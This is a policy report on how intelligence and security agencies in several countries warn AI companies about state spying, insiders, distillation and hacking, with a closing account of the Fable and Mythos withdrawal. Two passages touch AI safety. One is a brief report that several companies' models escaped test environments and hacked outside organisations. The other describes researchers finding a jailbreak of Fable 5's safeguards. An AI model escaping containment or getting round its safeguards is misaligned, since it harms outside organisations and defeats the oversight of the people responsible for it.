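| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one contributor, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million instead of 10.3 million. The published total is also the sum of all the collections, and the platform put more than four million items into each of the two main ones. If these were the same items, as seems likely, the number of different indicators was a little over half the published total.

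The collapse in 2022 had a similar cause. A federal agency that had contributed about nine million indicators stopped sharing. The feed's volume can rise or fall tenfold when one member joins or leaves, so it is a poor measure of how well the country shares information.

The fall in participation is more worrying, and auditors have repeatedly blamed CISA for it. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that a 2024 audit attributed the decline to a lack of outreach. The Record reports that the same audit faulted CISA for missing information about the programme's funding. A year later, the DHS Office of Inspector General found that CISA had still not done enough to recruit members.

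The quality of the indicators was also a problem, and better recruitment would not have fixed it. An audit of 2019 and 2020, when membership was still growing, found that the information was not always good enough to identify and stop threats, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. In the 2025 joint review, the Commerce Department complained that many AIS indicators still lacked the context to show whether they remained relevant. One of the Treasury's security teams had received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers were active. The team had chosen not to receive indicators through AIS and got them through AlienVault, an outside service that gathers them from many sources.

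CISA gives a more generous explanation. It says that when it designed AIS, many organisations had no good source of threat information, and speed was the priority. Commercial products now meet most organisations' needs, it says, and security staff want context and precision more than volume. This is partly convincing, because a company that already pays for a good feed loses little by leaving a free one. But it also means the government has to offer something companies can't buy, and intelligence from secret sources is the obvious candidate.

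CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) programme is not a good way to deliver alerts drawn from secret sources. It neither receives nor shares classified indicators, so CISA officials told auditors that classification caused it no difficulties. But this leaves the agency that holds the secret with the hard work of making the information releasable, as the NSA does before sharing information with AIS members. CISA ended its separate classified service for companies in December 2023 because it decided that the results did not justify the cost.

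The auditors approached 135 AIS participants, and the ten that replied, all private, called it useful. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants in 2024. That figure is a little misleading because one participant may be an industry group or a security company that passes the indicators on to thousands of others. For the same reason, Early Warning, with 13,178 members, may not reach 125 times as many firms as AIS.

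The future of AIS is uncertain. CISA told the auditors in 2025 that it had no near-term plans to close the service, even if the 2015 Act expired, but promised to evaluate its costs and benefits by the end of June 2026. It also plans to merge AIS into a new platform, Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services, which would combine government information with commercial feeds. Defense Daily's *CISA Solicits For Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence Platform* reports that CISA has asked companies to bid for a first version. A procurement forecast, HigherGov's *Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services (TIES) Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence (CTI) Platform*, put the contract's value at $50 million to $100 million and gave an expected award date of around April 2026.

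In October 2026, CISA announced a yearlong review of its capabilities as it rebuilds after staffing cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). An AI company deciding whether to connect its systems to AIS this winter might sensibly wait to see what replaces it.

### What an AI company will not learn from these alerts

Indicators work best against hackers who reuse their tools. If a foreign service sets up a new server for each victim, there may be nothing to match until after the theft. A firm that blocks the hacked home routers in the April 2026 advisory may also block its own customers, because the routers' addresses belong to ordinary households. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, warns that attackers are increasingly using AI to find software flaws, some of which will be hard to prevent or detect. It advises organisations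 to assume that somebody will break in and to watch for unusual behaviour on their networks, which a firm can do without already knowing the attacker's address.

AI companies also tend to rent their computers. A startup may train its model on a cloud provider's machines, whose IP addresses belong to the provider and can change from week to week. If the startup registers only its office IP address and its website with Early Warning, an intrusion on the rented machines might trigger no alert, or one that goes to the provider.

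Several of the threats that matter most to AI companies don't involve a break-in. For example, a fake recruiter might befriend an engineer who is allowed to open the training code. She could copy it to a memory stick and hand it over in person, without her laptop ever contacting a suspicious server. If she uploaded it to a popular storage service instead, the log would show an address that millions of people use every day. The company would be more likely to catch her by noticing that she had copied far more code than her work required.

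A hostile investor leaves even less evidence for a computer to detect. The founders of the London startup would have given the offshore fund's engineer access themselves, and Early Warning has no field for a fund's name.

Distillation, the copying of a model through its answers, also uses ordinary customer access. The distiller opens accounts and sends requests that may look harmless individually. The developer can see the evidence in its own records, as a pattern across many accounts. Early Warning checks for trouble at the addresses a company owns, but a distiller's requests come from addresses that belong to someone else, often an intermediary that also has honest customers. An agency that learned which accounts a distiller controlled would therefore have to contact the developer directly.

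## Confidential briefings to selected firms

If an agency knows that a particular customer is distilling a company's model, or that a particular recruiter is working for a foreign state, an official may have to speak to someone at the company, because the facts are too specific to publish and no automatic alert would cover them.

Speaking is also safer when the attacker may be reading the firm's email. SC Media's *ASIO establishes dedicated teams to counter nation-state cyber sabotage* (2026) reports that ASIO found state hackers had broken into an Australian critical infrastructure provider. The hackers had obtained the login details of active users, including IT staff, and were mapping the network for possible sabotage. They might therefore have read any warning that ASIO emailed to the IT department.

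A phone call from an intelligence agency warning a company that it is in danger can sound like fraud. Martin (2026), in *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*, recalls that the UK NCSC said in 2023 that some people it warned had assumed the caller was a fraudster. Other warnings arrived after criminals had deployed their ransomware, and the agency tipped off only about 2% of the organisations it had detected being attacked. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) now advises anyone who doubts a call to ring its hotline and quote a reference number. It is safer for a company to look up the hotline number itself, since a fraudster could supply a false one.

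### Whom to tell, where, and what they may repeat

If MI5 has permission to warn the thirty-person AI company about the fake recruiter, the officer still has several choices to make, starting with whom to tell.

The founder can change the company's priorities within an hour, but she is friends with both engineers and might confront them before anyone knows what they have told the recruiter. The security chief, if the company has one, will know how to check the logs quietly but may not be able to delay a product release. The board can approve money, but its members often include investors. If the London startup had sold a fifth of itself to the offshore fund, the fund's representative might have been among those briefed. At a small company, the best people to brief are probably the founder and whoever controls access to the code, once the officer has checked that the recruiter hasn't approached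 either of them.

The officer then decides how much to tell them, normally in unclassified form. Getting the founder cleared first is not realistic, because Britain's vetting service, UKSV, cannot say exactly how long an application will take, according to its *United Kingdom Security Vetting applicant*, and the recruiter will not wait.

Where a briefing takes place depends on how secret the material is. Officials can give an unclassified briefing in the company's meeting room, but staff in a small office will notice unexplained visitors, so a government building would be more discreet. A SECRET briefing needs a suitably secure room, with phones left outside. A video call is convenient but unwise if someone may have broken into the company's network.

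Both the agency and the founder need a record of the briefing. The agency has to be able to show later what it disclosed, to whom and with whose permission. The founder may forget within days whether the recruiter had already asked for the code or was about to. But a file called "MI5 meeting" in the company's shared folder would alert anyone with access, possibly including an engineer who is already helping the recruiter. The officer could instead leave a single printed page with the agreed facts, the recommended actions and a reference number, but nothing about the source.

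Before the meeting ends, the officer and the founder should also agree on what she may repeat, preferably including the exact wording. If they leave this vague, she could tell nobody or everybody, depending on how cautious or talkative she is.

### When the person who knows cannot explain

If the officer briefs only the security chief, and does so at TLP:RED, which forbids the chief to pass on what he hears, the company may not act on the warning in time. Suppose the chief asks the head of engineering to cut the number of people who can copy the training code from eleven to three by Friday, but can't tell her why. Most of the eight people who would lose access are working on a release due in two weeks, so she offers to make the change afterwards, which is reasonable given what she knows. The founder, who has not heard the briefing either, sides with her. The recruiter gets the code the following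 Wednesday, before access has been cut.

The security chief may also know too little about the training system to choose the right fix. Normally he would ask an engineer, but here he can't describe the threat to one, so he has to guess which copies of the code matter most.

The officer could solve much of this by agreeing a sentence that the security chief can repeat to any colleague, such as "The company has had credible government advice that someone is trying to get its code through its staff." This spoken tearline would leave out the recruiter, the foreign state and the two engineers, but would give the head of engineering a reason to delay her release.

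The sentence has a drawback if one of the engineers is already working with the recruiter, because she will hear it too. The company could call the change a routine access review, but companies do not usually postpone releases for those, and staff may resent the pretext when they find out. The pretext also would not help the other engineer recognise that her new friend is a spy. The officer knows more than the founder about how far the recruitment has gone, so the officer should say which risk is worse.

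It also helps to brief two people, one with authority and one with technical knowledge, and to use TLP:AMBER+STRICT where possible, since that label lets them tell colleagues who need to know. A senior person's authority can partly make up for a missing explanation. After Cloudflare received its briefing on the encryption discovery in December 2026, its chief executive could simply tell people which kinds of cryptography to treat as affected. A startup's security chief is much less likely to be obeyed without giving reasons.

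### Britain: MI5 contacts and the UK NCSC's schemes

In an April 2026 speech, Britain's security minister said he wanted a bargain that combined government's classified intelligence with companies' speed and engineering talent, because neither side can replicate what the other has (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*). The British schemes bring the two sides together, but they are designed mainly to get expertise into government.

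A firm concerned about spies or insiders deals with MI5, usually through NPSA's advisers. There is no membership scheme, and the advisers concentrate on the organisations that matter most to national security, such as those that run critical infrastructure. A startup is therefore more likely to deal with NPSA through Secure Innovation than through a personal adviser. Anyone can report a suspicion to MI5, but doing so doesn't entitle a company to hear what MI5 knows. Unlike its counterparts in Australia, Canada and New Zealand, MI5 publishes no annual report, so outsiders can't easily judge how many companies it briefs.

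**Industry 100** places company staff in UK NCSC teams part-time, between one day a week and one day a month. At one day a week, a startup gives up a fifth of an employee's working time. Applicants send a form and a CV, and if a team could use them, they talk informally before agreeing a placement. Every secondee needs a Security Check clearance. The employer keeps paying the salary, which the UK NCSC says is to maintain independence.

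Industry 100 had a record 160 participants in October 2025, 43 of whom had joined that year. Britain has 2,603 cyber security firms, according to *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026*, so the scheme would include only about 6% of them even if every secondee came from a different one. Many secondees come from other industries, and energy recently overtook finance as the most heavily represented part of critical infrastructure.

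The secondees' employers get contacts across government, a better understanding of how it works and a chance to influence its thinking, according to ITPro's *Inside the NCSC’s plan to create a national threat tracking A-Team*, which does not list advance warning of threats among the benefits. The UK NCSC's main evidence of success is that the teams hosting the secondees rated more than 80% of them as at least "valuable", which measures the benefit to the government rather than to the employers.

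An AI company might still find the scheme worthwhile. The UK NCSC has been adding AI specialists to it, and a company that sends a secondee gains a vetted employee who knows whom to call. But she isn't free to tell her company whatever she hears on her placement. Without permission to share it, she could be as restricted as the security chief briefed at TLP:RED.

**Cyber League** takes less time, with members joining UK NCSC analysts in workshops and discussion groups about current threats. The entry conditions in the UK NCSC's *Cyber League* (2024) are written for security companies. A member organisation must play a prominent role in cyber security and threat intelligence, sell security products or services to British customers, and either work across the full range of threats or have a strategic role in a critical sector. ITPro reported that, when the scheme opened, each organisation could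 put forward up to three people, who had to pass security checks and have lived in the UK for the previous five years.

The London startup that designs industrial materials would not qualify. A frontier AI company that sells tools for finding software flaws has a better case, but it would join as a security vendor rather than as a target of spies.

**NCSC For Startups** no longer takes new companies. Startups were asked to commit to a three-month or twelve-month programme, with at least two days a month on site, according to ITPro's *NCSC launches startup incubator to protect against national cyber threats*. More than 75 companies graduated, and they have raised over £526 million in total. Graduates quoted in *NCSC For Startups*, by Plexal, which ran the programme, credit it with sales training, introductions to customers and help preparing for investors. The programme existed to help young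 companies build security products, so it was never a good way to warn other startups about spies. Regular days at the UK NCSC must, however, have made it easier for founders to ask questions privately.

The programme's status is confusing. Plexal's *NCSC Annual Review 2025* reports that the UK NCSC's 2025 Annual Review praised it as "a powerful model for public-private partnership", but Plexal's own page now refers to its "conclusion". The website menu on the UK NCSC's *Understanding the threat* (2026) still listed the programme in November 2026, so founders could waste time on a scheme they cannot join.

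### Australia, Canada and New Zealand

Australia gives the clearest evidence that an agency can warn many organisations individually. In the year to June 2026, ASD notified organisations of possible malicious activity more than 4,400 times, almost 80% more than the year before. About half of these were individual notifications, and over 1,100 of them drew on secret material that officials had cleared for release, as Martin reports. Many were probably short technical messages rather than face-to-face briefings. Even so, ASD cleared secret material for release about three times a day, so the decision must have become fairly routine.

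The results are harder to judge, because ASD doesn't say how many recipients acted on its tip-offs or how many attacks it prevented. The tip-offs helped victims identify more than 360 incidents. In May, ASD warned 340 organisations about flaws in cPanel, a program for managing websites, and more than 60 of them turned out to have had an incident. That is a high success rate for a warning, but the warning came too late to keep attackers out of those organisations.

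ASD asks companies to report back and promises not to share what they tell it without their express consent. It also stresses that it is not a regulator, which matters to founders who want help but worry that asking for it means admitting wrongdoing.

ASIO deals with threats from spies and insiders, and it gives some sectors more attention than others. In 2021-22 it published unclassified assessments for industries such as mining, banking, health care and data storage, and briefed or worked with others, including quantum research, aviation and energy, according to NGM's *ASIO 2021-22 Annual Report*. It also worked directly with Australian victims of state-sponsored hacking. ASIO engaged with quantum researchers well before most of them had products to sell, which is a good precedent for AI startups.

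More recently, ASIO has concentrated on defence firms. The Office of National Intelligence's *ASIO launches Prying Mind Campaign* describes an awareness campaign for people in the industry. ASIO has made public one case that is a useful warning to other firms, though the company involved had already lost its designs. Somebody plugged an infected USB stick into a company laptop, which gave an outsider remote access to sensitive files. Cyber Daily reports that ASIO believes the person responsible was almost certainly working for a foreign intelligence service, which passed the stolen designs to a state-owned enterprise that made copies at scale.

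In Australia, workers at firms with no security department can report suspicious approaches directly to ASIO. Staff with security clearances should report to their security managers, while others in the defence industry can use an online portal called NITRO, according to Defence Connect's *ASIO warns foreign spies are stepping up targeting of Australia’s defence industry*. According to the portal, people should try their company's security manager first and contact ASIO directly if they don't have one. An engineer at a startup could therefore report a fake recruiter without asking her employer to set anything up, though what ASIO may tell her in return is decided separately.

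CSIS does not need a membership scheme to brief Canadian companies, since the 2024 law lets it approach any firm directly. But it made only 28 resiliency disclosures in 2024, so few technology companies can have received one. The law also limits the sharing of personal information, so if the recruiter case happened in Toronto, the founder and the two engineers would each hear only part of the story. CSIS would do well to encourage the engineers to talk to their founder.

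New Zealand's NZSIS runs the Protective Security Requirements, a set of security standards that core government departments must follow and companies can adopt voluntarily. Its regular contacts are therefore probably more in government than in technology firms. But New Zealand has few AI companies, so an officer could get to know most of their founders personally, which no American agency could do.

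### The United States: one agency that will visit, and several clubs

Any American company can call the nearest of the FBI's 50-plus field offices. The FBI is the obvious agency to ask about a fake recruiter, because it is responsible for domestic counterintelligence. It is also a police force, so unlike MI5, ASIO, CSIS and NZSIS, it has powers of arrest that it can use against the recruiter. But an FBI agent who comes to warn a founder may also want to interview her engineers and copy their laptops for a prosecution. Many founders will want a lawyer in the room, and the lawyer's first advice may be to say as little as possible.

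The FBI also runs two standing groups. InfraGard's members protect critical infrastructure and must be US citizens who pass an FBI check. The Domestic Security Alliance Council is for the security chiefs of very large companies. A leading AI developer might be suitable for both, but the thirty-person company would struggle to join either.

The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center shares threat information with defence companies and provides them with free security services. A firm qualifies if it has a Pentagon contract or subcontract, or access to the Pentagon's non-public information. For an AI company, taking on a small amount of defence work may be the simplest way to qualify. Some American services have shared classified indicators only with cleared providers, which use them to protect customers who cannot see them.

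CISA created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to plan and share information with industry, starting with large cloud, telecoms and security companies. It made sense to start with these companies because they can protect millions of customers at once. A startup benefits mostly through its suppliers, for instance when its cloud provider hears about a threat and blocks it.

The cuts of 2025 and 2026 have affected these routes unequally. FBI field offices are the safest from further cuts, because the bureau needs them for investigations whatever happens to its partnership programmes. The NSA's centre also has a firm basis, because the Pentagon needs to protect its own suppliers. The collaborative is in the weakest position, since CISA has lost staff and is still reviewing what it does. A company that joined before the cuts may find that its contact there has left the agency.

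The closure of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council in March 2025 made it harder for US officials to meet regularly with a dozen competing companies and work out a joint response, which a campaign against several AI developers would call for. The council had exempted meetings between officials and companies from a law that generally requires federal advisory committees to meet in public. An FBI agent can still brief one founder in private, because a briefing does not involve a committee advising the government.

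### Who gets left out

If the thirty-person AI company had no defence work and one of its engineers had moved to the country a year ago, the main routes would treat the company and the engineer as follows.

| Route | The company | The engineer |
|---|---|---|
| MI5 or NPSA briefing | Possible, if officials see a strong enough reason | Possible, if the material is unclassified |
| Industry 100 | Can apply, if it can spare someone | Likely to have trouble with vetting |
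| Cyber League | No, unless it is prominent in cyber security | No, under the five-year residence rule |
| ASD notification | Yes, if ASD spots a threat to it | Depends on whom the company tells |
| CSIS resiliency disclosure | Yes | Yes, about her own situation |
| FBI field office | Yes | Yes, at an unclassified level |
| InfraGard | Only through individual members | No, unless she is a US citizen |
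| NSA Cybersecurity Collaboration Center | No | No |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Direct contact is the most open route in every country, but a company cannot make it happen, because an agency must first notice the threat and decide to call. The schemes that a company can apply to join have the tightest entry conditions.

Companies with defence contracts have an advantage when an agency needs to pass on something secret, because they already have somebody who can hear it. Large firms such as Airbus and BAE Systems typically employ their own security controllers, who manage staff clearances, according to *Clearance and classification*. An AI startup may hold something just as valuable to a foreign state, but it has never had a contract that required it to employ a security controller.

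Foreign nationals are harder to include. A short stay in Britain doesn't necessarily rule out a clearance, as Senedd's *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020) explains to applicants for jobs at the Welsh Parliament, but the checks must turn up enough information to support a decision. That is difficult if the applicant has lived mostly in a country whose records British officials can't consult. At an AI company with researchers from all over the world, an engineer who understands how the training code could be stolen may have arrived only last year, and the employees who could get a clearance may lack that knowledge.

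Small companies have the advantage of being able to act on a briefing quickly. The security chief at a multinational may need weeks to get a restriction approved by legal, engineering and the board. The founder of a thirty-person company can make the same change within hours, provided that the officer who briefed her has told her what she may tell her staff.

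## Government channels to frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies hear from officials often, mostly because governments want to know what the newest models can do, while a thirty-person startup may go years without hearing from one. Officials give the companies warnings, and the companies give officials capability information, meaning facts about what a model can do. The same officials often handle both. For example, an official might warn OpenAI that foreign hackers have bought an employee's password, and an OpenAI engineer might tell the same official that an unreleased model can break into a bank's network. A company can supply plenty of capability information without ever receiving a warning.

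American officials worked on five channels to these companies in 2026.

| Channel | Who leads it | What it mainly carries | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security partnerships | Pentagon, Energy Department, ODNI and NSA | Warnings and security help, to companies | Due by 3 October; no partners announced |
| Early access to new models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Capability information, to government | Voluntary; NSA in talks with developers in August |
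| Vulnerability clearinghouse | Treasury | Software flaws, from AI companies to those who must fix them | Announced in July |
| Incident reporting system | White House task force | Reports of hacks and other failures, to government | Planned |
| AI information-sharing centre | Department of Homeland Security | Threat information, in both directions | Proposed in 2025; no sign that it has opened |

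Only the partnerships and the information-sharing centre would routinely bring warnings to the companies, and neither has visibly started work.

### The partnerships promised in June

The partnerships come from NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI and national security that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. Most of the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), as the memo is titled, concerns getting AI into the hands of soldiers and intelligence officers. Section 4(c) deals with protecting the companies that make it. Trump gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies", to help secure the country's most advanced AI against threats that include malicious distillation. The help may include:

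- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- assistance with vetting staff;
- joint security research that companies can't do alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres;
- technical support similar to what defence contractors get.

Help with vetting could be the most valuable of these to a company that hires worldwide. A company's own checks may turn up a false degree or a criminal record, but they won't show that an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer, which an agency might know. Vetting is also the most delicate kind of help, because a company that rejected someone on secret information couldn't explain why, and the applicant would have no chance to correct a mistake. The memo doesn't specify how agencies would handle such a case.

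An AI company without defence work can't get the free services of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, even if a foreign state wants its models. Section 4(c) would let the NSA offer similar technical support to a leading developer without a defence contract. A thirty-person company might still not qualify, because the partnerships are for "cutting-edge" technology and the agencies decide what counts.

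The section is worded so loosely that agencies could comply by running one exercise with one company, and the memo gives companies no rights. The list of agencies that Trump told to build the partnerships also leaves out the FBI and CISA, although the FBI's director and the homeland security secretary both received the memo. The FBI handles domestic counterintelligence, so it would be the agency best placed to deal with the fake recruiter if he turned up at a frontier company.

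Another part of the memo may make some companies less willing to join. Section 3(b) tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memo's policies. One such policy is that no company should be able to switch off or restrict an AI system that the military depends on. The introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes this as largely a response to the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, and the memo lists "threat intelligence sharing" as one possible reason. The government evidently expected that it might need to exchange threat information with a company it was otherwise trying to drop.

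### What had arrived by October

In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) listed a new partnership programme among the things due by 3 October, when the 120 days ended. The agencies do not appear to have announced any partners since, or any way for a company to apply.

They may have met the deadline in private. The memo didn't require them to publish the results, and a company may not want its customers to know that it needs help against spies. But a secret programme can reach only the companies officials already have in mind. A developer that has just built its first advanced model has no way to find the programme and volunteer.

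Public remarks from around that time suggest that officials were thinking more about testing models than about warning their makers. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that when National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke about working with industry on 1 October, two days before the deadline, he gave evaluation, guardrails and sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment) as examples of collaboration with the Commerce Department's testing centre. He thought industry was "increasingly aware" that it had to protect its technology from Chinese copying.

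Some frontier companies may get warnings through their ordinary government work. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memo mentions that in May the Pentagon reached agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. Supporting those systems probably requires employees with clearances, whom officials can brief without waiting for a new partnership. However, the engineers who keep a model running for the Pentagon may know little about how their company protects its training code.

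### An NSA centre with several jobs

Section 4(c) directs the NSA to work through its AI Security Center, since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center. The new name follows an executive order requiring the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

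The centre is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page gives the centre's official mission as promoting the secure development and use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. A frontier company that sells only to the public is marginal to that mission. But the NSA defines the centre's subject to include protecting models and training data from theft, the protection frontier companies need most. On the same page, the NSA promises "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry.

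The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August that the agency also wants "access to all the models" and that many conversations were under way with frontier developers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that he named no companies, and that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy inside government or using one to test classified networks. It also cites a New York Times account of the NSA using Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

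The NSA therefore buys from these companies, evaluates their models and is nominally their protector. To get good advice, a company has to describe its weaknesses honestly, for example that forty people can copy its newest model. It may hesitate to admit this to an agency that will soon help decide how the government treats that model. Defence contractors have faced a similar conflict for decades, but they have long-standing contracts and rules that most AI companies lack.

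### What companies tell the government

Three days before the memo, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that deals mostly with information about what AI models can do. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process to test how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are dangerous enough to be "covered frontier models".

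The process is meant to let a developer ask the government whether a model it is working on is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can then choose together which partners get early access, so that those partners can find and fix weaknesses in important systems before attackers have the same tool. The process is voluntary, and the order expressly gives no authority for a licensing system.

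Officials have good reasons to keep the tests secret. A published test would show attackers which hacking skills the NSA considers most dangerous, and a developer could train its model to do badly on it. But secrecy means the classification barrier applies here too. A developer whose model has been judged dangerous needs to know what the model did, and under the order, agencies will share their assessments only "as appropriate". A developer without cleared staff might learn that its model was judged dangerous without seeing the evidence.

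Secret results can also leak in distorted form. In June, Senator Mark Warner said he had heard from the NSA's director that Mythos needed only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems". Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that an American official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of an authorised security test of internal networks. Companies and the public had no published result to check either version against.

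The White House told developers in August that the testing programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This gap is strange because nobody can recall the copies of an open model if someone discovers a danger after release, whereas a company can withdraw a closed one.

The order also created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse for software flaws. It is supposed to stop companies scanning the same software twice, check that the flaws their models find are real and decide which repairs should go out first. If two companies report the same flaw separately, the software's maintainers, who may be volunteers, have to work out that both reports describe one problem while other reports wait. The White House announced the clearinghouse in mid-July, about two weeks after the deadline. Cairncross said that developers of open-source models were taking part, according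 to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), but he did not name the participants.

An AI company benefits from the clearinghouse because it runs the same software as everyone else and needs the same flaws fixed. But it won't learn from the clearinghouse whether a foreign intelligence service has been using one of those flaws to get into its network.

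The Commerce Department has tested models for longer than any of the agencies in the order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that in May the department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed to include "Super Intelligence", soon had to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order, a source told Axios. The order gave no role to the centre, which has continued testing, so companies may be unsure which office's opinion counts.

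### The October task force, without CISA

On 4 October Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*, its heads are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Emil Michael from the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, share the leadership with them.

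The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders began by commissioning a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and they warned companies that "delayed notification" of problems would not be tolerated. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael will build a system for AI companies to give the government early notice of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other issues.

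These reports would go from companies to the government, but officials could easily turn them into warnings for other companies, and the system should be built to allow this. If one developer reports that somebody has stolen an engineer's login by a new method, officials could remove the company's name and tell the other developers the same day. Most of that information would never have been classified, so no source-handler would have to approve its release.

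Clayton's position could also help AI companies get warnings based on secret material. The task force's chairman is also the Director of National Intelligence, who has the final say in disputes between agencies over tearlines. He can therefore overrule an agency that is withholding a warning an AI company needs, as long as another agency knows about the report and asks. There is no public sign that Clayton has used this power for an AI company.

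The day after the White House AI task force was announced, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that Trump wants it to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and critical infrastructure. CISA already works with infrastructure operators but has been missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the task force could struggle without CISA.

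The loss is smaller for frontier companies because CISA depends on other agencies for secret intelligence. But CISA publishes warnings, runs the government's indicator feed and knows how to write for people without clearances, and the task force will need all of this if it wants to send anything out.

CISA remains active in AI policy. It signed the September advisory on distillation, and in October it joined the NSA and the Commerce Department's centre in issuing guidance for frontier developers. According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, that guidance followed a summer in which several companies' models escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. Unlike a warning about a state threat, the guidance is about containing models rather than keeping out spies, though some measures, such as watching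 for unauthorised connections between internal and external systems, help with both.

### An information-sharing centre still on paper

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which companies exchange news of attacks with each other and the government. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump called for one for AI. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first for a technology rather than a sector.

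Seven months later, in February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen told reporters that the plan for the AI information-sharing centre was "a pre-decisional memo right now", with several options under consideration and no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that officials wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did. That concern was sensible in the first few months, but by December 2026, more than sixteen months after the plan, the centre does not appear to have opened, and a little duplication would have done less harm than the delay.

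A distiller may split its requests evenly among ten developers, so that none sees enough to be sure its model is being distilled. If the ten could compare payment details and patterns of use through a trusted hub, they might recognise one customer behind all the accounts. An agency could add what it knows about the customer's employer. The law that protects companies when they share such information is due to expire on 11 December, so the first members of a hub opened this month might have legal protection for only a few days.

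Andersen also described plans to replace the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a forum the government closed in 2025. The new framework would explicitly cover cyber security and let CISA set up working groups on single topics, with room for companies that had no clear place under the old one. A group on AI model theft would fit well within this framework.

### The Fable and Mythos withdrawal

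A channel works only if companies believe it's safe to talk, and a dispute in June 2026 tested that belief. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend networks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

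On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department banned all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using either model anywhere in the world. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

Anthropic and the government disagree about what went wrong. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and its unwillingness to address the government's concerns. Officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. The senior official also claimed that, during the calls that Friday, Anthropic said its chief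 executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed it, but said this kind of letter did not require them to.

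Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had first asked Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes, again without giving details. The source denied that there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

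Anthropic has the stronger published evidence on the technical question. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the one demonstration attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran those tests itself, though, and the government has published nothing comparable. Two anonymous sources give conflicting accounts of whether the company brushed officials off on the phone.

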